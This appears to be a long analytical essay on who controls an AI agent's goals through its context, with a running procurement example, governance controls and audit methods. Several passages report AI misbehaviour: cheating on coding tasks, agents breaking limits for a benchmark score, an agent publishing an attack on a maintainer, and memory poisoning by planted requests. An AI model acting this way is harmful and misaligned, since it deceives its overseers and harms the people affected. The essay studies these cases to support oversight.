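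Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, collected figures that illustrate the mistake. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each combination. The choice of model accounted for 40.9% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and the prompt for 36.4%. Particular pairings of model and prompt accounted for 12.1%, and differences between repeated runs for 10.6%. If the researchers had tested a single model, the model's share would have been zero by design, and the share due to the prompt would have risen, on average, to

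(36.4 + 12.1) / (36.4 + 12.1 + 10.6) ≈ 82%

even though the prompts had no more effect than before. The prompt mattered far less for the number of ideas, where it explained 4% of the variation and the model 51%. Brainstorming is a long way from purchasing, and these percentages depend on which models and prompts the researchers chose. But they do show how easily a fixed factor drops out of the accounts.

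Training doesn't stay fixed for long either. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports a shopping experiment that researchers partly repeated when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version. With the same catalogue, the toilet paper that agents chose most often changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, the most popular office lamp changed brand, and one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25.1%. Both versions are now old, but an operator could see a similar change in purchases when a supplier updates a model, even if no curator has edited the context.

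Training also affects how strongly context influences an agent. In Vaid's coding experiments, one accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate to 96%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. A curator who wanted to encourage cheating could have strongly influenced gpt-5.6-luna but apparently could not have influenced Claude Opus 5.5.

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that training leaves most everyday choices open. No developer has trained a model to prefer supplier A to supplier B, so the choice has to depend on something in the context. This reply seems right in the purchasing case, because the agent is willing to buy from either supplier, but it doesn't work for the bribe. The premise therefore holds for choices that training leaves open, as long as the operator keeps the same model.

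### Who decides what is in the context

The claim that curators decide more of the context than principals do has to be about curators who aren't principals, because principals are also curators whenever they write or select text. Measured by length, that claim was false at the start of Anthropic's illustrative coding session. The user's request came to 45 tokens, after about 7,850 tokens from other sources, but Anthropic wrote 4,200 of those, and as the developer it is a principal. The claim becomes more plausible as an agent opens files and web pages, though a short instruction can still have more influence than a long document.

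Many other curators act on a principal's behalf. The procurement team, for example, maintains its wiki because the company asked it to. If the company can inspect and correct the team's work, the goals the agent gets from the wiki are arguably the company's own.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the company can see. Economists study such arrangements as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates decisions to an agent (usually a person) without knowing everything the agent knows or does. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. If both parties have the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve the principal's interests. But an agent that shares the principal's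 aims can still do something the principal doesn't want if their information differs.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the theory to AI agents, which may have better or different information than their users. In the purchasing case, though, the best-informed party may be a curator. If the procurement team never uploaded the reports of A's punctual deliveries, the AI agent can't use them and the buyer doesn't know they exist. The company has formal authority over the people to whom it delegated the wiki, but it has little control over what they leave out because it can't easily see the omissions.

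Much context also has no single author. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an attempt to take a working agent system apart for a university class. Every significant design choice was a decision about context, but these decisions had been made at different times and "often by different hands". Vishnyakova similarly complains that companies let their agents' context form from haphazardly connected knowledge bases, uncoordinated policies and unfiltered logs instead of designing it. At the telecoms company TELUS, over 70,000 employees independently configured more than 21,000 AI assistants, and Vishnyakova notes that the company hasn't publicly explained what keeps the assistants from working against each other. Even the storage services for an agent's memory are often determined by the company's existing cloud contract.

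"Whoever controls the context" may therefore refer to nobody in particular. People can share control, as the shareholders of a large company do, but the claim then becomes that many curators jointly influence the agent's goals, often without knowing about each other. That is much less striking than the original claim, and it doesn't identify whom a dissatisfied buyer should contact.

### Correcting for how the documents were chosen

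The last premise is stronger than the argument needs. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* cites research in which journalists distort their readers' beliefs by choosing among true observations. It also cites evidence that readers of selected information trust it too much, though not completely. Curators would still have considerable influence over an agent that only partly corrected for their choices.

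An ideal agent that knew how a curator had chosen its documents could correct fully. Return to the new supplier with a 0.3 chance of being suitable, where 80% of the reports on suitable suppliers and 40% of those on unsuitable ones are favourable. Suppose each supplier has five reports and the curator shows the agent the best two. An agent that takes them for a random sample and sees two favourable reports puts the chance of suitability at 0.63, so it buys. An agent that knows the rule understands that two favourable reports mean only that at least two of the five were favourable. The probability of that is

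suitable: 1 − 0.2⁵ − 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.993

unsuitable: 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.663

The odds that the supplier is suitable rise only from 0.3/0.7 to (0.3/0.7) × (0.993/0.663) ≈ 0.64. The corresponding probability, 0.39, is below the agent's threshold of 0.5, so the agent doesn't buy. One sentence explaining how the curator picked the reports would have changed the decision.

Real models may not use such information so well. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tested a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 72 attempts to sway its selection through text in a description. All 72 still succeeded when each description was rewritten as a statement by its publisher. With an added warning, 51 succeeded. Only 3 succeeded when a program located the suspect sentence and wrapped it in a note with the speaker's name, a label marking the claim as unverified, and an instruction not to let the claim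 determine the selection.

The note worked partly because it told the model how to treat the claim and the model obeyed, so its success doesn't show that the model had learned to discount claims from interested parties. The correction also came from outside the model, which means that whoever designs the program that writes the notes is another curator who can influence the model. The experiment tested only one small model, which fell for every attempt before the researchers tried to protect it. Newer and larger models may do better. In the memory experiments by Liang and colleagues, for example, notes that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reckless barely affected Fable 5.

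Competition between curators can help even when the agent doesn't correct for how its context was selected. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* describes a 1996 model of a trial by the economists Froeb and Kobayashi. The jury naively treats the evidence as a random sample, but if both sides pay to produce evidence, it reaches the decision it would have made with full information. Similarly, if advocates of A and of B could both add reports to the knowledge base, neither would control the order, even if the agent were naive. The result requires both sides to take part, and a small supplier may have nobody inside the company to advocate for it.

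### Power over what gets considered

Even if all four premises were true, it would often be wrong to say that the curator sets the agent's goals. One-sided reports, or an approved list that omits A, can lead the agent to order from B while its goal is still to find the cheapest reliable supplier. But the curator clearly has some kind of power.

Political scientists ran into a similar difficulty in the 1960s. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, observed that sociologists consistently found power in local communities to be concentrated, while political scientists consistently found it to be widely spread. Robert Dahl, a leading political scientist, studied power by looking at who won when a community made decisions. The textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power* (SLCC Pressbooks) summarises Bachrach and Baratz's reply that people also exercise power by shaping values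 and procedures so that only issues "comparatively innocuous" to them come up for decision. A study of decisions alone would miss this agenda-setting power, because the issues it keeps off the agenda are never decided.

An operator who reviews only the agent's decisions is in the same position. The log shows that the agent compared three suppliers and chose the cheapest, and nothing in it looks wrong. Supplier A isn't listed as rejected because the agent never considered it.

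The political theorist Steven Lukes later added a third kind of power, which shapes people's desires and beliefs against their own interests. A note that overstates the cost of late deliveries resembles this, since it changes what the agent gives weight to. But as far as anyone knows, the agent has no interests at stake in the choice of supplier. The company bears the cost, so the curator exercises power over the company through the agent.

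### Developers, operators and the owners of context

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the best case that developers hold the real power. They expect that, by default, the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication will also run people's agents and make them serve the companies' interests. Users would still give the instructions, but the company could favour its own products or those of advertisers. Users would also find it hard to leave because the agent had learned so much about them. The paper instead proposes agents that answer only to their users and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

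A developer could have this influence without knowing anything about a particular purchase. A model's slight preference for the developer's marketplace, whether from training or the system prompt, could affect millions of orders. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) adds that system prompts reflect their creators' values and usually remain hidden, although companies could publish them. The case is weaker because Kapoor and colleagues are making a forecast, mostly about consumer products. A manufacturer that rents a model can switch to a competitor's, and a preference for one marketplace wouldn't affect a choice between two bracket suppliers outside it.

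*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that whoever configures the agent, usually the operator, sets its goals. It starts from the sociologist Max Weber's point that a formal right to command doesn't guarantee obedience. With human employees, there has always been a gap between the two. According to the paper, an AI agent has no ambitions of its own, so it is a "perfect instrument" for the people who decide its objective, its permitted actions and the data it uses to determine its authority. In the purchasing case, the operator also picks the model, chooses which stores to connect and can cut off any curator.

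This seems to me the best of the three cases for an agent inside a company, but "perfect instrument" overstates it. In the trading simulations, several models kept buying for an old goal after the operator's instructions changed. An agent with no ambitions can still fail to obey its operator because it follows the wrong text.

The best argument that the owners of context set the goals rests on the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that formal authority is the right to implement one's preferred choice, and real authority is the capacity to do so. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. The same reasoning applies to people who prepare the options for an AI agent. The buyer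 has the formal authority to choose between A and B, but the people who maintain the wiki may have more of the real authority. Vishnyakova adds that this influence grows as agents work for longer, because each decision depends less on the original request and more on everything the software has supplied since.

Vishnyakova then qualifies the slogan, arguing that control of context is necessary but not sufficient for controlling an agent, while control of "intent" is sufficient. Intent here means the company's explicit priorities and what it is willing to sacrifice for them. The example is the payments company Klarna, whose customer-service agent handled two-thirds of enquiries and saved about $60 million. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in cutting costs and that service had suffered. According to Vishnyakova, nobody had told the agent how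 to balance savings against customer loyalty, so it pursued savings.

That is an outsider's interpretation, and it doesn't rule out simpler explanations, such as an agent that wasn't good enough at the job. The distinction is also less clear than it looks, because a company's written priorities still have to reach the agent as text in its context, and whoever can edit that text is a curator. But if Vishnyakova is right about Klarna, the agent's goal came from a gap in its context, and none of the three candidates deliberately chose it.

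*How to Count AIs* concludes from cases like this that an agent is best described as having its own goals, because it mixes six vague and conflicting sources and the result copies neither the user's aims nor the developer's. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that humans define the objectives, constraints, success criteria and stopping conditions, and that talk of a system's own goals hides the people who are accountable. Its example is models that broke through their intended limits while pursuing a benchmark score. On this view, the models had found an unforeseen way to reach the goal they were given, rather than adopting a new one.

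The two seem more opposed than they are because "who sets the goal?" can mean several things. An agent's goal may differ from anything a person had in mind, and someone may still be responsible for the results.

### Four questions instead of one

Four questions can usefully replace this one: whose changes would alter the agent's conduct, who intended that conduct, who could reverse it, and who is accountable for it.

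People need different answers for different purposes. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012), a dialogue about power, Lukes borrows a list of these purposes from the political theorist Peter Morriss. We may want to know who can bring something about, whom to blame or praise, or how much freedom a society gives its citizens. As an example of the first, Lukes repeats a remark that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. Similarly, a salesperson at supplier B wants to know whose change would alter the order, while an angry finance director wants to know who is responsible for it.

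The table applies the questions to three cases. In the first, the purchasing agent orders from supplier B because the wiki defines a reliable supplier as one that has passed the procurement team's audit, and supplier A hasn't been audited. In the second, the agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software maintainer. In the third, an assistant recommends a business that has planted a request for favourable treatment in its memory.

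| Question | Purchasing agent | MJ Rathbun | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose change would alter the conduct? | The wiki's editors; the buyer, by defining "reliable" | Unclear: probably the operator, perhaps the agent's own edits or a change of model | The business; the user who clicked its link; the assistant's developer |
| Who intended it? | Nobody | Probably nobody, possibly the operator | The business |
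| Who could reverse it? | The editors or their managers; the buyer, if someone notices in time | The operator, for the post but not its effects | The user, by deleting the entry |
| Who answers for it? | The company | The operator in principle, nobody in practice | Unsettled |

The procurement team's influence over the order is accidental. Its members wrote the definition for colleagues and may not have known that an agent would read it. The buyer could have overridden the definition with a few words, but had no reason to. The company answers to its shareholders for the extra cost, and inside the company the blame may well fall on the buyer who approved the order. Vishnyakova discusses this danger using Elish's (2019) term "moral crumple zone", which means a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had no real influence over.

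In the Rathbun case, the question about reversal has the clearest answer. Whatever caused the attack, the operator could have taken the post down or stopped the agent, but left it running for six days. Nobody else was well placed to intervene. By the operator's account in The Shamblog, they switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator is also anonymous, so the party with the most control hasn't been held accountable. Scott Shambaugh, the target, thinks the exact sequence of events hardly matters to other people, because the case shows that such personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace. That seems right for potential victims, but someone who wants to prevent the next attack still needs to know whether to change the identity file, the model or the level of supervision.

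The planted memory is the only one of the three cases with a clear intention behind it. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, which their makers promote as a way for websites to build a presence in AI memory. But the business needs the user to click a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the assistant with the memory request already filled in. The request arrives as part of the user's message, so under the published rankings of authority it would appear to have the user's authority. A user who clicks helps to set the assistant's goal without intending to, and is also the person best able to delete the memory. The developer could block such requests for everyone, as Microsoft says it has begun to do.

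Microsoft also points out that many of these sites have comment sections. If an assistant treats a whole site as authoritative, it might also trust a stranger's comment there. The stranger would then influence the recommendation, even though the business that planted the memory didn't intend that.

### When the answer is nobody

Both sides of the dialogue accept that there can be power where nobody intended the outcome. Lukes thinks people can have power through unintended effects and through failing to act, provided that identifiable people could have made a difference. The company's managers could have reviewed the audit rule and didn't, so by his account they count as powerful. Hayward thinks this is too narrow. Housing markets in older American cities disadvantage the poor partly through the independent choices of renters, buyers, lenders and planners, none of whom controls the result.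 Hayward would still speak of power here, because the constraints come from society and people could change them.

Lukes's account is probably enough for an agent inside a single company. The company can put someone in charge of the whole context layer, and if it doesn't, its managers are responsible for that decision. Hayward's account fits better when an agent draws on the open web, where thousands of unconnected authors shape what it reads. Hayward and Lukes agree that people can share political responsibility for an outcome they all contributed to, even if none of them was at fault.

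Asking whose change would alter the conduct raises a further difficulty, because several texts can each be enough to produce it. Suppose the wiki contains the one-sided reports, which raise the agent's estimate of the probability that A delivers late from 0.2 to 0.4, and finance's policy file contains the note that sets the cost of a late delivery at 150 instead of 50. The agent's expected costs are then as follows.

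| Text in the context | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and note | 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 160 | 110 + 0.1 × 150 = 125 | B |
| Reports only | 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 120 | 110 + 0.1 × 50 = 115 | B |
| Note only | 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 130 | 110 + 0.1 × 150 = 125 | B |
| Neither | 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 110 | 110 + 0.1 × 50 = 115 | A |

The agent still orders from B if either the procurement team removes its reports or finance removes its note. Each team can truthfully say that its text made no difference to the order. The agent goes back to ordering from A only if both teams remove their text.

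Two texts can also produce a result that neither would produce alone. Suppose the reports raise the estimate of A's lateness only to 0.25 and the note raises the cost of a late delivery only to 80. With the reports alone, A costs 112.5 and B costs 115. With the note alone, A costs 116 and B costs 118. The agent chooses A in both cases. With both texts in the context, A costs 120 and B costs 118, so the agent orders from B. Either team could change the order by withdrawing its text, but neither could have predicted the effect from its own document. Someone would have to read both, and a company where each department maintains its own files may not have assigned anyone to do that.

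## Governing shared context

A company can assign someone to read the wiki and the policy file together. Shared context needs this oversight more than a single agent's prompt does, because one edit affects every agent that reads the text. Suppose the purchasing agents at twelve plants load the same policy file and together place 300 orders a month for a bracket that A and B both sell. On the original figures, B's expected cost is 5 higher than A's. A line that wrongly sends all these orders to B would cost the company 1,500 a month, although no buyer would see a loss of more than 5 on any order. The same line would cost about 125 a month if only one plant's agent read it.

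Shared context also lets the teams responsible for its facts set priorities without anyone noticing, as the procurement team did when it defined "reliable". Nobody had asked the team to decide how much extra the company should pay for an audited supplier. Human buyers who found the definition too strict could have ignored it, but agents apply it to every order.

### What each control prevents

Most of the available controls are familiar from software development and record-keeping. The last column of the table shows how each would affect the line "B is our preferred supplier" if someone submitted it as a fact.

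| Control | What it prevents | Effect on the disguised preference |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Text that nobody feels able to correct | Gives a doubtful buyer someone to ask |
| Separate permission to write facts and norms | Record-keepers setting priorities | Stops it only if someone recognises it as a norm |
| Review of changes | One person's edit reaching every agent | Catches it if the reviewer asks who decided this |
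| Version history and rollback | Edits that nobody can trace or undo | Doesn't catch it, but makes it easy to remove |
| Provenance | Claims without a source | Catches it, because there is no decision to cite |
| Expiry date | Text that outlives the reason for it | Limits how long it lasts |
| Notice to users | Influence that the buyer can't see | Lets the buyer object after the first order |

Separate permissions are the hardest of these to enforce, because software grants permission to edit a file, not to write a certain kind of sentence. A reviewer can sort the sentences by asking what evidence would show each one to be false. For example, the delivery log could disprove "B delivered 90 of its last 100 orders on time". But "B is our preferred supplier" is true only if someone with the authority to choose B has done so, whatever the log shows, so the reviewer should ask who made that decision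 and when.

The owner of the company's norms should also approve definitions such as "reliable means having passed our audit", because they can act as norms even though they can't be false in the ordinary way. Reviewing individual sentences won't catch a one-sided collection of true reports, since every sentence would pass. Finding that kind of bias requires testing the collection as a whole.

### One line from proposal to withdrawal

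In March, a procurement officer at the hypothetical company wants to add "B is our preferred supplier for brackets" to the policy file. The officer may write facts about suppliers but not norms, so the officer submits the line as a fact, citing B's delivery record. The reviewer sends it back because delivering on time doesn't show that the company has chosen B.

The officer then gives the real reason, a rebate of 2,500 a month that B has offered until 30 June if all twelve plants buy their brackets from it. The reviewer splits the proposal into a fact, "B delivered 90 of its last 100 orders on time and A delivered 80", and a norm, "For brackets, choose B unless it costs over 15 more". The fact goes into the file with a link to the delivery log, and the norm goes to its owner, the finance director, who can now see what it would cost. Choosing B adds 1,500 a month in expected costs and brings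 in 2,500, a net gain of 1,000 for the company. The director approves the norm until 30 June.

The agents at one plant use the new version for a week while the reviewer checks that their orders change as expected. The other plants then receive it. Each order from B now includes a short notice that the agent followed the bracket policy and that A's price was 10 lower.

In May, B stops paying the rebate. A buyer who has seen the notices asks why the plant is still paying 10 more, and the director withdraws the norm. Restoring the March version of the file would also delete the delivery figures, so the director issues a new version that removes only the norm. If no buyer had asked, the norm would have cost the company 1,500 a month until it expired on 30 June.

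Withdrawing the line doesn't undo all its effects. By then the agents have placed several hundred orders with B, and any contracts they signed will stand. Some agents may also have stored notes such as "we use B for brackets", which may keep the old behaviour going after the line is withdrawn, as in Tallam's experiment. The director therefore also needs a list of the notes, summaries and skills that drew on the line.

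### What current products control

Products already offer parts of this. Salesforce's *Agentic Context* describes a service that assembles an agent's context on each turn from stored memories, conversation history and customer profiles. Before delivering the text, the service removes any objects, fields or records that security rules block and applies further rules about which agents may use which data. Each package of context has an identifier that engineers can use to trace problems.

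These filters control who may read a text, but they do not check whether the text steers the agent that reads it. The purchasing agent is allowed to read its own policy file, so a disguised preference in that file would pass every filter. Filters can even make a collection one-sided. If the records of A's punctual deliveries are in a system that the agent is not allowed to access, it will see only the complaints.

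*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control from what it calls action control, which covers what an agent may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. Action control could stop the agent from signing a ruinous contract, but it wouldn't catch the preference either, because buying from B at 110 is well within what the agent is allowed to do.

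Vendors of context layers address the problem more directly. Snowflake's *The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents* (2026) recommends versioned, reviewable changes and human approval of improvements that agents propose. It also describes a record of how an agent reached each answer. In its example, a user asks why the customer churn rate differs from last week's report, and the record shows that the definition has changed from version 2.3 to 2.4. A buyer could use a similar record to see that the definition of "reliable" had changed, but not to judge whether the change was good.

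*What an Enterprise Context Layer Actually Is* (Sankar, 2026) proposes a life cycle in which a company creates, tests, approves, deploys and eventually retires each piece of context. AI can build, test and review the context, but people approve and deploy it. Sankar also wants someone to check whether the world has changed since an owner verified a text, but doesn't say how often, so a company has to choose its own review dates. When a text that feeds several others changes, the company can update the others automatically, ask each of their owners to review the change, or keep the old versions running until someone certifies the new ones. Automatic updates would spread a disguised preference fastest, while waiting for certification could leave agents following different rules for weeks.

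Two of Sankar's ideas make it harder to keep facts and norms apart. First, a skill combines a procedure with the norms that limit it, so an expert who updates the procedure can also edit the norms. Second, the layer is meant to learn from use, so that "a repeated exception becomes an explicit policy". If buyers often choose B for rush orders, the system might propose that as a rule. Sankar includes human review and certification before an exception becomes policy. Without them, a habit could become a norm that no principal had chosen.

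All of this advice comes from companies that sell the products, and none of them reports whether the controls reduce unwanted steering. The evidence is better that keeping records needn't make agents less capable. In Zhang and colleagues' system, every edit creates a new version, and each selection of files delivered to an agent has its own identifier. When a source changes, the next session receives a notice and can accept the update, and a project can return to an earlier selection by changing one pointer. Agents solved 64.6% of a set of coding tasks with this system, compared with 59.6% with the best conventional memory system and 44.4% with no memory.

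The same researchers also found evidence that a file's own statements about its authority are unreliable. One of their nine test rules depended on the agent respecting a priority written in ordinary language, and agents failed it in every run, whichever software delivered the file. A policy file that begins "these rules override the wiki" may therefore not take priority over the wiki.

### Rules for memory that keeps changing

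A reviewer can read every edit to a policy file but not every note that an agent stores. In March 2026, Lam, Li and colleagues proposed an automatic alternative to human review in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. Their design, Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM), places a checking program between the agent and its memory store.

When the agent tries to save a note, the program rejects it if it contradicts a protected set of core facts. When the agent searches its memory, the program leaves out notes that the user isn't allowed to see, that lack a trusted source or that are out of date. The store also has two parts, a working memory that the agent can rewrite and a log of original observations that it can only add to. The program periodically corrects the working memory against the log. This is meant to prevent distortions such as "I like mild spicy food" becoming "likes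 spicy food" and later "loves very spicy food".

To decide when a note is stale, the program gives it a weight

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the note, η sets how fast notes age, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 90 days and κ at 1, the weight of an unused note falls below 0.5 after 62 days. But each retrieval sets t back to zero, so a note that the agent uses every week never goes stale. If the purchasing agent regularly retrieves "the buyer prefers B", the rule will preserve exactly the note that does the most steering. An expiry date fixed on the calendar doesn't have this weakness.

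The check on new notes also has a gap, because "Prefer B" doesn't contradict any fact about either supplier and would pass unless the protected set already contained a norm against it. Whoever writes the protected set would have a great deal of influence, since every later note has to agree with it.

Lam and colleagues support the design with a mathematical argument. If each rewrite of the memory adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewrites is at most Tε. Correcting the memory after every N rewrites limits the error to about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves. With 100 rewrites and a correction after every ten, the limit falls from 100ε to roughly 10ε. The argument assumes that the corrections work, which is what a user would most want to know.

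Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a set of principles, not working software, and their paper doesn't test it. They offer three hypotheses for others to test, one of which is that the checks will slow down saving memories. They also expect a conflict between stability and learning, since a memory that resists bad changes may also resist good ones. Wang and colleagues' test of a separate store for users' constraints offers some indirect support for SSGM, but that store was much simpler and protected instructions from loss, not gradual distortion.

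### A published specification and a named lead

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether a shared statement of priorities changes what agents do. In its experiments, teams of Claude agents worked on tasks with two conflicting goals. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test set would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The share of cases caught therefore reflected the priority that the agents gave to safety.

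Each team had one manager agent and eight coders, all running on the same model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changes to the teams, running each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table gives the average gains across models. The last column shows how much of each gain came from agents testing the finished program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

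| Change to the team | Gain in cases caught | Share of gain from testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| A designated safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Both | 32 points | 62% |

The manager agent wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and all the coders received it. The document hardly changed how often they tested the program or noticed problems. The researchers infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. The safety lead was a coder with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Only combining the document with a safety lead reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents. The combination was also the most reliable change in a second task, building a news recommender, although teams running on Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short of single agents.

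The document's effect is good evidence that one shared text can change how a whole team balances two goals. In this case, the team protected patients better at a higher cost, but a shared text could presumably make a team prefer supplier B in the same way.

Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. Naming one coder as responsible helped considerably, though the effect varied across models. This favours a single named owner over a general appeal to everyone who edits the wiki. Agents were also unreliable at reviewing each other's work, even when instructed to look for safety problems. They were reviewing code, not changes to context, and all the models were Claude models, but the result is a reason not to leave the review of norms entirely to AI.

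### The AI Act and security guidance

European law regulates AI systems more by their purpose than by the text they read. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes "high-risk" takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended by the Digital Omnibus, a package that took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed other parts of the article but not this rule. The duties for listed uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

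Text alone can change a system's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose AI system with a prompt template and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't altered the technology. Buying brackets isn't a high-risk use, so a preference for B wouldn't make the company a provider in this way. But if someone added a skill for ranking job applicants to the shared context layer, the company could acquire new legal duties through an edit that no lawyer had seen. The AI system's original supplier wouldn't have to help if it had clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

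For systems that are already high-risk, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The term covers changes that were not foreseen in the first assessment and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. Schnurr's list of changes that might qualify includes new data sources and revised system prompts that enable new capabilities. The paper leaves open whether a personnel department's change to the weights used to rank candidates would count. That case resembles finance's note about the cost of late deliveries, since the new weights change the priorities but not the software. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

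The law is least clear about goals that nobody chose. Schnurr thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because the article is written for cases where someone has modified the purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems do cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. But that leaves open who is responsible if the purpose came from accumulated notes and precedents.

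Security guidance deals with context more directly. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open-source community, announced an Agent Control Standard in September, along with a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. A separate OWASP list for agents includes "memory and context poisoning". In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), a co-lead of that entry argues that stored context can shape future decisions and deserves the same scrutiny as passwords and other credentials. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's summary, recommends checking what goes into memory, separating users' memories, scoring sources and letting unverified entries fade. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes a free tool with snapshots, rollback and labels for different classes of source.

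These measures overlap with the controls in the purchasing example, but their main purpose is to keep out attackers. The procurement officer is a trusted employee with permission to edit supplier records, so a system that scores sources would probably rate the officer's line highly. The company therefore still needs someone to ask who decided on the preference.

### Slower updates and central control

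Review delays good changes as well as bad ones. In the bracket example, a useful norm was worth 1,000 a month, so a week's delay costs about 250. A harmful norm costs 1,500 a month, or 4,500 if nobody notices for three months. If p is the share of proposed norms that are harmful, a week's review pays for itself when

4,500p > 250(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 5%, or one proposal in 19. This assumes that reviewers catch every harmful norm and that their time is free, so the real threshold is higher. The calculation also suggests reviewing facts more lightly, since a program can update delivery figures from the log without waiting for anyone.

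Staff need a faster way to change norms in an emergency. If B goes bankrupt on a Friday, the agents shouldn't keep ordering from it until the finance director returns on Monday. Requiring approval only for additions would be risky, because deleting a norm can also steer an agent. Removing a limit on orders from B, for example, would favour B. A safer arrangement would let the staff on duty suspend a norm for a few days and notify its owner, who would then decide whether to withdraw the norm.

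Central control is a more serious problem because whoever approves the norms decides what agents across the whole company give weight to. Human buyers who disagreed with the finance director could argue, delay or interpret a rule generously, while agents may apply it thousands of times without objecting. Sankar warns against separate "context islands" whose contents contradict each other, but separate files also limit the damage from a bad edit, and plants can have good reasons to use different norms. At a plant where a late part stops the assembly line, a late delivery might cost 150, which would make B the right choice. A company-wide figure of 50 would send that plant's orders to the wrong supplier.

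A company could let the plants set such figures and have the centre set only the limits, such as how much extra any plant may pay for punctuality. It could also publish its norms to all staff, with the name of whoever approved each one, so that a plant manager can dispute a figure before the agents act on it. Someone else should approve the finance director's own proposals, or the director will have the same unchecked influence that the procurement officer had.

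## Auditing context for objectives nobody approved

Even with a review process, a company that has used agents for a year will have stored notes, summaries and old documents that nobody reviewed. An auditor looks for objectives embedded in the text that agents already read. The auditor records what an agent received, labels each item, measures what the collection covers, and then tests how the text affects the agent's choices.

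### Recording, labelling and measuring coverage

The record should contain the exact text the model received at each step. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) records the system prompt, tool descriptions and full message history. With shared context, the auditor also needs to know which version of each file the agent read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, finds little work on auditing and warns that without stored provenance an auditor can only guess which record caused an action.

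The auditor then labels each item as a fact, a norm or a precedent, because each needs a different check.

| Text | Label | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| "B delivered 90 of its last 100 orders on time" | Fact | Whether the delivery log agrees |
| "Choose B unless it costs over 15 more" | Norm | Who approved it, and whether the approval still stands |
| Ten past orders from B | Precedent | Whether the reasons for those orders still apply |
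| "B is a trusted supplier" | Fact and norm | What the writer meant, and both checks above |

Measuring coverage requires a source outside the knowledge base. Suppose the delivery log shows 100 deliveries from A, of which 20 were late. The knowledge base contains accurate reports on 16 of the late deliveries and 24 of the punctual ones. An agent that treats these as a fair sample will think A is late 40% of the time (16 out of 40) instead of 20%. By comparing the knowledge base with the log, the auditor can see that it covers 80% of A's late deliveries but only 30% of its punctual ones. Arguments have no such log, but Yang and colleagues' stance score can at least show which way an agent's answers lean.

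Memory stores need a different method because the original conversations may be gone. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes simulating users whose preferences the researchers know but the agent doesn't. The agent helps these users with a series of tasks and stores what it learns. The researchers then try to reconstruct each user's preferences from the memory store alone, which shows what the agent failed to keep. The company could simulate a buyer who wants to confirm large orders but not small ones, and check whether the memory store records both parts of that preference.

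### Removal, swap and placebo tests

The basic test of an item is to remove it and repeat the task many times:

effect of an item = rate of a choice with the item − rate of that choice without it

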